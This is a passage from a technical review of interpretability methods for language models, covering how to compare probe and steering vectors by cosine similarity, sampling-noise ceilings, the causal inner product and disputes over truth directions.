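So the readout becomes $M_{B \to A}^\top w$, which is the earlier rule with $M_{B \to A}$ in place of the inverse.

Directions transferred much less well under the wrong rule. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma using the rule for displacements, the probes achieved between −10% and 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe, compared with 86 to 91% under the right rule. When they transferred Gemma's mean differences to the other two models using the rule for readouts, the mean differences had between −13% and 7% of the steering effect of those models' own vectors, compared with 62 to 81% under the right rule.

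When each kind of vector was mapped by its own rule, probes kept 81 to 91% of their performance and mean differences kept 44 to 93% of their effect. The mean difference kept a smaller share in 11 of 12 cases. This is weak evidence that models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it. AUROC is compressed near its maximum, and on a scale without this ceiling the count falls to 9 of 12. The 12 cases also share three models, and the maps fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text. Nine of the cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand.

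Sentiment vectors transferred from LLaMA and Qwen to Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they steered Gemma with 72% and 70% of the effect of that mean difference. All three vectors are displacements, so the low cosines can't be the result of comparing different kinds of direction. Sadeghi and Becker think that most of the length of Gemma's own vector lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. This is consistent with that vector's AUROC of 0.63 and with the positive cosines, up to 0.64, for the other members of the family.

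### Detecting invented names and refusing to describe them

Galeone and colleagues focused on the angle between the directions for detecting and controlling a concept. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented places and things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented names, even though its activations perfectly separated the two groups of questions from layer 5 on.

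Galeone and colleagues built one detector as a mean difference. They built the other from the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token, by subtracting the rows of confident opening words such as "The" and "Paris" from the rows of cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". They built the control direction the same way, subtracting the rows of compliant words from those of refusing words. The two detectors had a cosine of 0.11, and the researchers conclude from this that detection corresponds to a whole class of directions. The control direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the word-based detector and −0.06 with the mean difference. Unrelated directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

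A row of the output matrix is a readout, because the model computes a token's score as the dot product of its row with the final activation (after a normalisation step). The mean difference is a displacement. Two of the three numbers, 0.11 and −0.06, therefore compare a readout with a displacement, and a change of units could alter both. The 0.11 is compatible with two detectors for a single variable, since the two-coordinate example gives the same cosine if the second coordinate's standard deviation within a class is 0.1 instead of 0.25 and the correlation stays at 0.9.

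The sign of −0.06 is more robust than its size. Invented names scored 24.9 lower on average than real ones along the control direction, so moving activations toward "invented" lowers the score for refusing words. Consistent with this, Galeone and colleagues found that adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often and invent more.

The 0.12 does compare two readouts, but the word lists overlap. The detector averages the rows of five cautious words and subtracts the average of five confident ones. The control direction does the same with four refusing and four compliant words. "I" counts positively in both and "The" negatively in both, while "It" is positive in the detector and negative in the control direction. If the rows of different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, these three words alone would give

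$$\cos = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} = \frac{0.05}{0.447} \approx 0.11 .$$

That is nearly the whole effect. The estimate is rough because real rows are not perpendicular, but rebuilding both directions without the three words would check it.

Galeone and colleagues argue that the choice of words can't explain the result, because four models with different vocabularies gave cosines between 0.12 and 0.20. But they used the same words in every model, so the overlap was present in all four. The same objection applies to the near-identical values before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200).

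Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the direction that controls it does not predict whether the behaviour can be steered. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest cosine between the two, 0.20, and refused every question about an invented name, while Gemma 2 9B had a cosine of 0.13 and made up answers. For the choice between plain JSON and JSON inside a code block, one vector both detected and controlled the behaviour, so the cosine was 1 by definition. A mean-difference direction for the same choice was nearly perpendicular to that vector.

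They also rotated the word-based detector 15 degrees toward the control direction and steered with the result. Refusals on questions about plausible-sounding invented things rose from 13% without steering to 60%, with one false refusal in 55 questions about real things. This test compared the rotated vector with no steering, not with the unrotated detector. On 20 easier questions, steering with the unrotated detector produced refusals in 85% of cases and steering with the rotated one in 90%, a difference of one question, so the rotation may have contributed very little.

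### Which vectors can be compared directly

The way researchers obtain a vector determines its kind, whatever they later use it for.

| Vector | Kind |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | Displacement |
| Principal component of paired differences | Displacement |
| SAE decoder vector | Displacement |
| Activation pattern of a probe | Displacement |
| Weights of a logistic regression or discriminant | Readout |
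| SAE encoder vector | Readout |
| Row of the output matrix | Readout |

Two displacements from the same layer and token position can be compared directly once they are in the same units, and so can two readouts. But some extraction methods give different results depending on the units used during extraction. Rescaling the coordinates can change which ones vary most, and therefore the principal component. It can also change how a penalty on a probe's weights affects the fit. Two teams that use the same method but rescale differently can therefore extract vectors that still differ after both are converted back to the original units.

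A readout and a displacement can be compared only after one is converted into the other's form. Multiplying the readout by the covariance of the activations turns it into a displacement. Converting the displacement into a readout instead requires the inverse covariance, which is much harder to estimate with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, so the first conversion is usually better. The covariance should come from the data on which the comparison is supposed to hold, because the same probe converts to a different displacement on film reviews than on legal contracts.

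For two readouts, a covariance-weighted cosine (the Mahalanobis cosine) is usually more informative than converting both, because it measures how similarly they score the same texts. For one readout and one displacement, the plain dot product is often more useful, because it measures how much the score changes when activations move along the displacement.

The cosine similarity between honesty probes and honesty mean differences is 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. Both figures compare a direction for reading honesty with a direction for changing it. The higher figure doesn't show that the two methods match better on honesty in Llama, because the cosine would also be higher there if Llama's probes were more strongly regularized relative to the data, or if its activations varied more equally in all directions.

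## Cosine similarity and where to set a threshold

It makes sense to compare two mean differences from the same layer and token position by their cosine, but no fixed threshold justifies calling them the same. The cosine between unrelated vectors depends on the model's dimension and how its activations vary, while the cosine between two estimates of the same vector depends on the number of examples. A cosine of 0.5 is usually far higher than chance would produce, but two small samples for a single concept can also give that value.

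### The chance level

Let $u$ and $v$ be random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, and choose the axes so that $u$ lies along the first one. Their cosine is the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $v$ add up to 1 and are equally large on average, so the average squared cosine is $1/d$. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. In Gemma 2 2B, where $d = 2304$, the standard deviation is about 0.02.

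A cosine of 0.1 in that model is almost five standard deviations from zero, and random directions would reach it in fewer than two of every million pairs. But when the cosine is $c$, the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other is $c^2$, which is only 1% for a cosine of 0.1. A cosine larger than chance would produce shows that two vectors are related, but the relation could be something as simple as both datasets having longer texts on the positive side.

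Random directions are also too easy a comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the sampling errors in a mean difference vary in the same way. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, two vectors made only of such errors typically have a cosine of about $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. If ten directions hold 90% of the variance in equal parts, this is 0.28, compared with 0.02 for random directions. A more realistic chance level comes from shuffling the labels of one dataset many times, extracting a vector each time and recording its cosine with the vector from the other dataset.

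### The ceiling set by sampling noise

Now take two mean differences, $v$ and $v'$, for the same concept, from separate samples with $n$ examples per class. Each is the true difference $\Delta\mu$ plus an error. The errors are independent, so the dot product $v \cdot v'$ averages $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2$. The errors also make both vectors longer. If $V$ is the within-class variance summed over all coordinates, each class mean has an error with total variance $V/n$, and the squared length of a mean difference averages $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2 + 2V/n$. The expected cosine is therefore roughly

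$$c_n \approx \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{2V}{n\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}} .$$

With $V = 100$ and $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2 = 25$, the cosine is 0.50 at $n = 8$, 0.80 at $n = 32$ and 0.94 at $n = 128$. A team that required a cosine of at least 0.9 would therefore reject its own replication at $n = 32$.

The formula fits the measurements by Scherbakov and colleagues fairly well. From their cosines at 8 stories per side, it predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, the same range they measured. It predicts 0.98 for halves of their full set, slightly less than they found.

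Many studies overstate the ceiling by comparing samples that overlap. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from small subsets of contrasting pairs with a reference vector from 500 pairs, for 36 behaviours. For most behaviours, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and the thesis concludes that about 150 are enough. But the 500 pairs include the subset. Let $r$ be the total variance of the paired differences divided by $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2$. A subset of $m$ pairs then has an expected cosine of

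$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r/500}{1 + r/m}}$$

with the reference, whereas two separate samples of $m$ pairs have $1/(1 + r/m)$. A cosine of 0.95 with the reference at $m = 150$ corresponds to only 0.86 between separate samples, and 0.9 at $m = 100$ corresponds to 0.76.

### Correcting for unreliability

The same reasoning gives a correction. Suppose method 1 and method 2 produce vectors from separate samples. Let $c_{11}$ be the cosine between two vectors that method 1 gives on separate samples of that size, and let $c_{22}$ be the same for method 2. Noise leaves the average dot product between the methods alone but lengthens both vectors, so

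$$c_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{c_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{c_{11}\,c_{22}}} .$$

Charles Spearman published this correction for correlations in 1904. If the observed cosine is 0.60 and each method's self-agreement is 0.80, the corrected value is 0.75. If method 1's self-agreement is only 0.50 and method 2's is still 0.80, the corrected value is 0.95, and the two methods may well be estimating the same vector.

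The samples have to be separate because the two methods usually use the same examples and so share sampling errors, which can raise the observed cosine. The solution is to split the data into halves, compare method 1 on one half with method 2 on the other, and compute $c_{11}$ and $c_{22}$ between the same halves.

The correction is nearly useless for very noisy vectors. If repeat runs of each method produce vectors with a cosine of only 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the observed cosine becomes an error of 0.5 in the corrected one. The correction also works less well for probe weights, because the penalty used in training shifts them systematically, and adding examples from the same distribution reduces that shift only slowly.

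A corrected cosine close to 1 with a narrow margin of error is the strongest evidence cosine similarity can provide that two vectors are the same. The correction and the margin of error account only for errors from the choice of examples. If both datasets confound the concept with the same thing, the corrected cosine will also be close to 1.

### Why a threshold doesn't define sameness

If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A should be the same as C. A cosine threshold breaks this rule. With cosines $c_{AB}$ and $c_{BC}$, the third can be as low as

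$$c_{AC} \geq c_{AB}\,c_{BC} - \sqrt{(1 - c_{AB}^2)(1 - c_{BC}^2)} .$$

If direction A has a cosine of 0.8 with B, and B has a cosine of 0.8 with C, the cosine between A and C can be as low as $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so A and C can be about 74 degrees apart. If a fourth direction D has a cosine of 0.8 with C, A and D can be about 111 degrees apart, which is a cosine of −0.35. With a threshold of 0.9, the cosine between A and C can still be as low as 0.62.

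When several papers each compare their vector with the one from the paper before, the newest vector may not resemble the oldest, even if every paper reports a high cosine. Checking this requires computing the cosine between those two vectors directly.

A high cosine also doesn't guarantee that two directions have similar effects. Suppose the later layers respond to an activation through its dot product with $(1, -2)$. Adding $v = (1, 0)$ raises that response by 1. The vector $u = (0.9,\ 0.44)$ has almost the same length as $v$ and a cosine of 0.9 with it, but adding $u$ raises the response by only 0.02. The component of $u$ perpendicular to $v$ is almost half as long as $u$, and it cancels nearly all of the effect. How well cosines predict whether a direction works on other data also needs to be tested, as studies of truth directions have done.

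### Components that several concepts share

Mean differences for different concepts can look alike because the datasets have something in common. Write two of them as $v_1 = s + a_1$ and $v_2 = s + a_2$, where $s$ is the shared part, the specific parts $a_1$ and $a_2$ have equal length, and all three are perpendicular. Then

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert a_1\rVert^2} .$$

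If the part that two directions share is three times as long as the part specific to each, their cosine similarity is 0.9 even though the concepts have nothing in common.

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) put short framings before questions to make a model treat a question as, for example, an exam, a high-risk task or a request from an expert. They wrote 200 pairs of prompts for each of six such states and tested five models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. In a principal component analysis of the six mean differences, the first component explained 68 to 97% of the variance. They interpret this component as a shared signal that the prompt "has been modified". But the weights of their linear probes for the six states were nearly perpendicular, with a largest absolute cosine of 0.25 and an average below 0.06 in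 every model. They conclude that the six states are independent.

The variance figures don't establish the shared signal, though it is plausible. Principal component analysis gives long vectors more weight. If six vectors are all perpendicular and one is ten times as long as the rest, the first component explains about 95% of the summed squares, even though the vectors have nothing in common. A standard analysis also starts by subtracting the average of the six vectors, which removes anything they all share equally. The cosines between the mean differences would settle this, but Li and colleagues don't report them.

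It is also doubtful that the signal represents "modified". Both prompts in each pair have a framing, such as "You are a mathematical expert" and "You are a small model that often makes mistakes", so a signal for "modified" would appear in both and cancel. Tone is a better candidate because it would not cancel: most of the positive framings are more formal or demanding than their opposites, which tend to be casual (a friend's question, a practice problem, an explanation for a child).

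The fact that the probes are nearly perpendicular is hardly informative either, because probes that have learned nothing are nearly perpendicular too. In the smallest model, the best probes for audience expertise and intentionality were right 55% and 50% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The typical cosine between that model's six probes was 0.04, close to the 0.03 expected for random vectors in its 1,024 dimensions. In Llama-4-Scout, the probe for audience expertise was right 43% of the time, and its cosines with the other five were all 0.00. All the accuracies for that model and for the largest one are multiples of one seventh, which suggests a test set of seven examples, too few to tell whether a probe that scored well was just lucky.

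There are two further reasons for low cosines here. First, Li and colleagues took each probe from the layer where it was most accurate, so in the 14-billion-parameter model they compared vectors from layers 4 to 18. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that comparing vectors across layers requires an explicit map from one layer's activations to the other's, even when both layers have the same number of dimensions. Second, probe weights include corrections for variation unrelated to the concept, so two probes for the same concept can have a low cosine.

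The comparison lacks a second probe for each state, trained on other examples at the same layer. If two probes for perceived risk had a cosine of 0.8, then the cosine of 0.06 between risk and effort would be good evidence that the directions differ. If the two risk probes also had a cosine of only 0.06, the low cosine between risk and effort would not be evidence of a difference.

Li and colleagues support their conclusion by adding all six directions at once and checking whether each behaviour moved as predicted. Five of the six behaviours did in one model, but across all five models only 16 of 30 did, about as many as expected by chance.

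A shared part can be removed by subtracting the average of several concepts' mean differences from each one, but this also removes any real overlap between the concepts. For models that process images and text, *ConceptBasis* (2026) instead fits all concept labels together in one regression, so that the direction for "airplane" doesn't include the sky that usually surrounds one. This requires some examples in which one concept appears without the other.

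### Changing only the prompt format

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much a vector depends on the prompt's format. They used multiple-choice questions about 36 assistant behaviours, such as whether it accepts changes to its goals, and extracted mean-difference vectors at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat. Their seven formats combined up to three elements: an answer appended to the question, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples.

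| Formats compared | Cosines between their vectors |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| With an appended answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| With an appended answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Without an appended answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |

The behaviour, questions, model, layer and extraction formula were the same throughout. Sampling noise can't explain cosines as low as 0.07, because each vector came from 250 pairs, enough for a ceiling of about 0.9 for most behaviours by the estimate above. Token position explains some of the gap. Braun and colleagues recorded the activation at the answer when one was appended, and otherwise at the last token before the answer, where the model is about to produce one. But token position doesn't explain cosines of 0.32 to 0.44 among formats that all stop before the answer.

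On average, steering with any of the seven vectors made the intended answers more likely, and no format was clearly best. The thesis reports that the formats mostly agreed on which behaviours were easy to steer, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. They agreed much less on individual questions, and the format with only the five examples was negatively correlated with many of the others. Depending on the format, steering moved between 29 and 43% of the answers the wrong way. Vectors with similar average effects can therefore help on different questions. The same problem arises with cosines among categories of refusal.

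Formats with an instruction gave much more stable vectors. With an instruction and no appended answer, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviours. This stability may be misleading, because if the same instruction precedes every question, each difference includes the effect of the instruction's wording, and averaging over more questions doesn't remove it. A different wording could give an equally stable vector that points in a different direction. A high noise ceiling shows that a procedure is repeatable, but testing whether the vector depends on the procedure requires changing the format.

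A useful test compares vectors for the same behaviour across formats and vectors for different behaviours within one format. If the honesty vector from format A is closer to the politeness vector from format A than to the honesty vector from format B, the vectors reflect the format more than the behaviour. Psychologists have long used a table of such comparisons, called the multitrait–multimethod matrix, to check questionnaires.

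### The causal inner product

Everything so far uses the ordinary dot product, which gives every coordinate the same weight. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that nothing in a model's training singles out this choice. A model computes the probability of the next token $y$ from its final activation $h$ and the token's row $g_y$ in the output matrix:

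$$P(y) \propto \exp(h \cdot g_y) .$$

Replacing every row $g_y$ with $Ag_y$ and every activation $h$ with $A^{-\top}h$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves all the probabilities the same but generally changes the cosines between rows and between activations. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it can't favour one set of cosines over another.

Park and colleagues add a principle to choose one. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as the language of a word and the gender it refers to can (king, queen, roi, reine). A causal inner product is one that makes the vectors of all such pairs perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the value of one separable concept says nothing about the value of the other. This leads to

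$$\langle w, w' \rangle_C = w^\top C^{-1} w' ,$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the output rows over the vocabulary, and $w$ and $w'$ are differences between rows, such as "queen" minus "king". The assumption leaves $d$ numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they have no principle for choosing them.

A difference between output rows is a readout. Under this inner product, the matching displacement, which changes the target concept and leaves separable ones alone, is $v = C^{-1}w$. A small example shows how much depends on the choice. Let

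$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The ordinary cosine between the two readouts is 0.88. The matching displacements, $(0.5, 2)$ and $(0.5, -2)$, have an ordinary cosine of −0.88. The causal inner product of the readouts is $1 - 1 = 0$. So the same two concepts are nearly parallel, nearly opposite or perpendicular, depending on which vectors and which product we use. For steering, zero is the right answer here, because adding $(0.5, 2)$ to the activation raises the score along $w_1$ by 2 and leaves the score along $w_2$ unchanged.

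Park and colleagues used pairs of words to extract directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. For male to female and most of the other concepts, the word pairs shared a common direction. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not. Adding the male-to-female direction to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

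However, this product makes almost everything perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applied the same transformation to emotion words and found "joy" words spread around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Categories of random words, such as toaster, penguin and submarine, also came out perpendicular, as did concepts in an untrained output matrix. Weighting by $C^{-1}$ spreads the rows as evenly as possible over all directions, and evenly spread vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A causal cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are separate. Values clearly above chance, like those among the verb forms, are more informative.

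*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to hierarchies, where the vector of a general concept should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors of a specific concept and the general one. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested this with concepts from mathematics, estimating their vectors from activations rescaled to have equal variance in all directions. It measured a cosine of −0.67 to −0.68 where the theory requires 0, and −0.70 when the general concept was unrelated. If the vectors are equally long, a concept and its parent had a cosine of about 0.1 and unrelated concepts about 0.02, so the rescaling had made even a concept and its parent look almost unrelated.

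In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the directions in $C$ carry any meaning. They transferred concept vectors between languages in 17 models after rescaling with $C^{-1/2}$, then repeated the transfer with a fake matrix that had the same variances along random directions. The real matrix beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases and the fake one in 51.0%, so neither helped. But in theory, $C^{-1/2}$ is the right rescaling for readouts, and $C^{1/2}$ is the right one for mean differences of activations. If the transferred vectors were mean differences, like most vectors in the paper, the test provides little evidence about the theory.

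Their other main result fits the theory better than they suggest. Differences between output rows lay mostly along directions in which the rows vary a lot, while mean differences of activations tilted toward directions in which the rows vary little. The formula $v = C^{-1}w$ predicts this contrast, because it shrinks a vector along high-variance directions and stretches it along low-variance ones. The effect in activations is modest, though. On a scale where 0 means no tilt and negative values mean a tilt toward low-variance directions, mean differences averaged −0.28, compared with about −0.20 for random directions. In 4 of the 17 models, the concept vectors showed no stronger tilt than random ones.

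For most extracted directions, the causal inner product cannot yet replace the ordinary one. Park and colleagues derived it for the final activation and left intermediate layers as an open question. Their method also requires concepts that pairs of single words can express, which excludes honesty and sycophancy. The freedom to change coordinates also varies within a model. Attention heads compare two vectors, a query and a key, through their dot product. Yao and colleagues show that transforming all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves the model's computation unchanged, so the cosine between two keys can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. This transformation does not affect the residual stream, so the objection does not apply to cosines there.

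### What to report with a cosine

Yao and colleagues ask researchers to state what object they extracted, how, at which point in the network, and which property they claim for it. For a cosine between two concept vectors, this means giving:

- whether each vector is a readout or a displacement, its layer and token position, and any rescaling of the coordinates
- the number of examples, and the cosine between vectors from separate halves of the data for each method
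- the cosines that shuffled labels produce
- the cosine with a different concept in the same prompt format, and with the same concept in another format
- every pairwise cosine, if there are more than two vectors

With these numbers, the same cosine can support opposite conclusions. In this invented example, two studies each compare two honesty vectors and get 0.60.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
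| Observed cosine | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cosine between halves, for each method | 0.62 and 0.60 | 0.97 and 0.96 |
| Corrected cosine | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Cosine with politeness, same format | 0.05 | 0.55 |

In study A, the two vectors are as similar as the noise allows, and more examples would probably bring them closer together. In study B, more examples would barely change the similarity, and the honesty vectors are only slightly more similar to each other than to the politeness vector.

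## Agreement in predictions: the case of truth directions

Two directions can count as the same if they give new inputs similar scores, even if the vectors point in different directions. The new inputs must include some for which competing interpretations of the directions predict different scores. For example, if all the true statements in a dataset are familiar and all the false ones are unfamiliar, a truth direction and a familiarity direction will score the dataset alike. Distinguishing them requires statements that are true but unfamiliar, or false but familiar. Since 2023, researchers have variously reported one truth direction, two, and many, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the statements they tested.

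### Accuracy, scores and errors

Suppose two probes each classify 90 of 100 statements correctly. They agree on all 100 statements if they make the same ten mistakes, on about 82 if their mistakes are unrelated, and on 80 if they never make the same mistake. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two probes detect the same thing.

Correlated scores can mislead too, because any two probes that separate the classes have correlated scores for that reason alone. Let a probe's signal-to-noise ratio $s$ be the gap between its average scores for true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class. If the classes are equally large and $r$ is the correlation of two probes' scores within a class, their correlation over the whole dataset is

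$$\rho = \frac{r + s_1 s_2/4}{\sqrt{(1 + s_1^2/4)(1 + s_2^2/4)}} .$$

With $s_1 = s_2 = 4$ and Gaussian scores, each probe has an AUROC of 0.998. $\rho$ is 0.8 even if $r = 0, meaning that the probes' rankings are unrelated both among the true statements and among the false ones. To find out whether two good probes agree on anything beyond the labels, one has to look at $r$ or at which statements both get wrong, and the AUROC tables usually used as evidence in the dispute about truth directions include neither.

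### One truth direction or two

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made the early case for a single truth direction. They ran simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers through three LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activation at the full stop. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words. The two kinds of statement have little in common apart from being true or false, so this is good evidence that the models represent something shared by both.

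They also tested whether the probes merely detect probable text. For plain statements about Spanish words, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that the largest model assigned to the statement. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.89, because the most probable ending of a negated statement is often false. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Probes trained on text with probable and improbable endings did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements, so the models must represent something about truth beyond probability.

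The same experiments show that two directions can classify statements about equally well and still differ greatly in their effect on the model. Logistic regression and the difference of means had similar accuracy on the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark then took each direction, extracted from statements about cities, and added it to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations to try to make the model treat false Spanish statements as true. The difference of means produced 77% of the full change in the model's verdicts, and logistic regression produced 13%.

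Methods for detecting truth had trouble with negation from the start. Earlier in 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann) found that two existing methods failed to generalise "in very basic ways". One of them, a small neural network trained on plain statements, lost roughly 20% of its accuracy on statements with "not". Linear probes turned out to have the same problem.

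In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed a solution with two directions, which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) retest in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Let $\tau$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $p$ be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Leaving out everything else that varies, the activation is

$$x \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P .$$

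The vector $t_G$ marks truth in both affirmative and negated statements, while $t_P$ marks it in affirmative statements and has the opposite sign in negated ones. For statements about cities, $\tau p$ is 1 whenever the city is in the country, even if the statement is negated. So $t_P$ behaves like a direction for association, a possibility that Marks and Tegmark had raised.

The difference of means is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. Scoring negated statements along $t_G + t_P$ puts the averages for true and false statements

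$$2\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\,\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

apart. If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the direction transfers. If $t_P$ is longer, the scores come out reversed. If they are equally long, the gap is zero and the two differences of means are perpendicular. Yet $t_G$ on its own still classifies both kinds of statement, provided it is itself perpendicular to $t_P$. A failed transfer and a cosine of 0 are therefore compatible with a shared truth direction. Training on both kinds together recovers it, because $t_P$ cancels in the average, and Marks and Tegmark did find that adding negated statements to the training data improved transfer.

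### Layers, prompts and harder statements

The balance between $t_G$ and $t_P$ changes with depth. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negated versions. The two directions were roughly perpendicular a few layers later and aligned after that. This fits the formula if $t_G$ grows relative to $t_P$.

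Poulis and colleagues measured this in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$.

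Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition inside the network rather than a fixed property of truth directions. They also say the early probes capture sentence polarity, which seems slightly off. A polarity detector would give all affirmative statements the same score, but these probes separated true affirmative statements from false ones, so it is more accurate to say that they are associated with polarity.

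Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed probes' failures on negated statements to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and used one layer in each model, so some of the failures may only mean that the layer was too early. Their most useful result is a control that used a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Probes on this copy had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on data where probes on the trained model reached 1.0, so the probes alone can't create a truth direction.

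The prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. In the early and middle layers, the new probes for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those trained without the question. Probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned with each other, so the model seems to process a statement differently when it is asked to judge it.

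Some probes transferred surprisingly well. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements about cities, and 1.0 when the prompt asked for a judgement. Others failed to transfer even between closely related tasks. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. Checking two cities requires no counting, so the first probe may have learned to read the result of that shortcut. The five-city sentences are also longer, which could explain part of the gap.

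### Separate probes for separate tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* uses a different label, which is whether the model answered a question correctly. Its seven tasks included general knowledge, biology and school mathematics. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge tasks but mostly not to biology or mathematics. Sparse probes, which use only a few coordinates of the activation, shared over 30% of their coordinates for pairs of tasks where transfer worked and under 15% for most other pairs.

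In the same paper, probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. Even the best weighted combination of the six separate directions didn't close the gap. But a single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, and so did the sum of their directions. The researchers take this as further evidence that the directions are perpendicular. One could equally take it as evidence for a universal truth direction, since one vector classifies every task.

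Neither conclusion follows from the joint probe alone. Suppose there are $K$ kinds of statement, and truth in kind $k$ moves the activation only along its own direction $e_k$, perpendicular to all the others. A probe along $e_k$ is at chance on every other kind, and the kinds share no truth variable. But the sum $w = e_1 + \dots + e_K$ separates true from false statements of every kind. If the scatter is equally wide along every $e_k$, the sum has a signal-to-noise ratio of $s/\sqrt{K}$ for each kind, where $s$ is the ratio for the probe along $e_k$ alone. With ten kinds and $s = 8$, the sum's ratio is 2.5, which gives an AUROC of 0.96.

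Leaving out a whole kind of statement during training can distinguish a common direction from a sum of separate detectors. A common direction should still work on the omitted kind, whereas the sum has no part that responds to it. With six training tasks, the results of this test were evidence against a common direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained on more than 40 datasets and concluded that a universal direction may exist. Ying and colleagues summarise their results as showing that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while training on the full collection gave robust transfer to new tasks. The number of datasets could explain the disagreement, because a probe trained on only six can rely on features specific to each, and training on 40 makes it harder for those features to displace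 one that works everywhere.

### The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis

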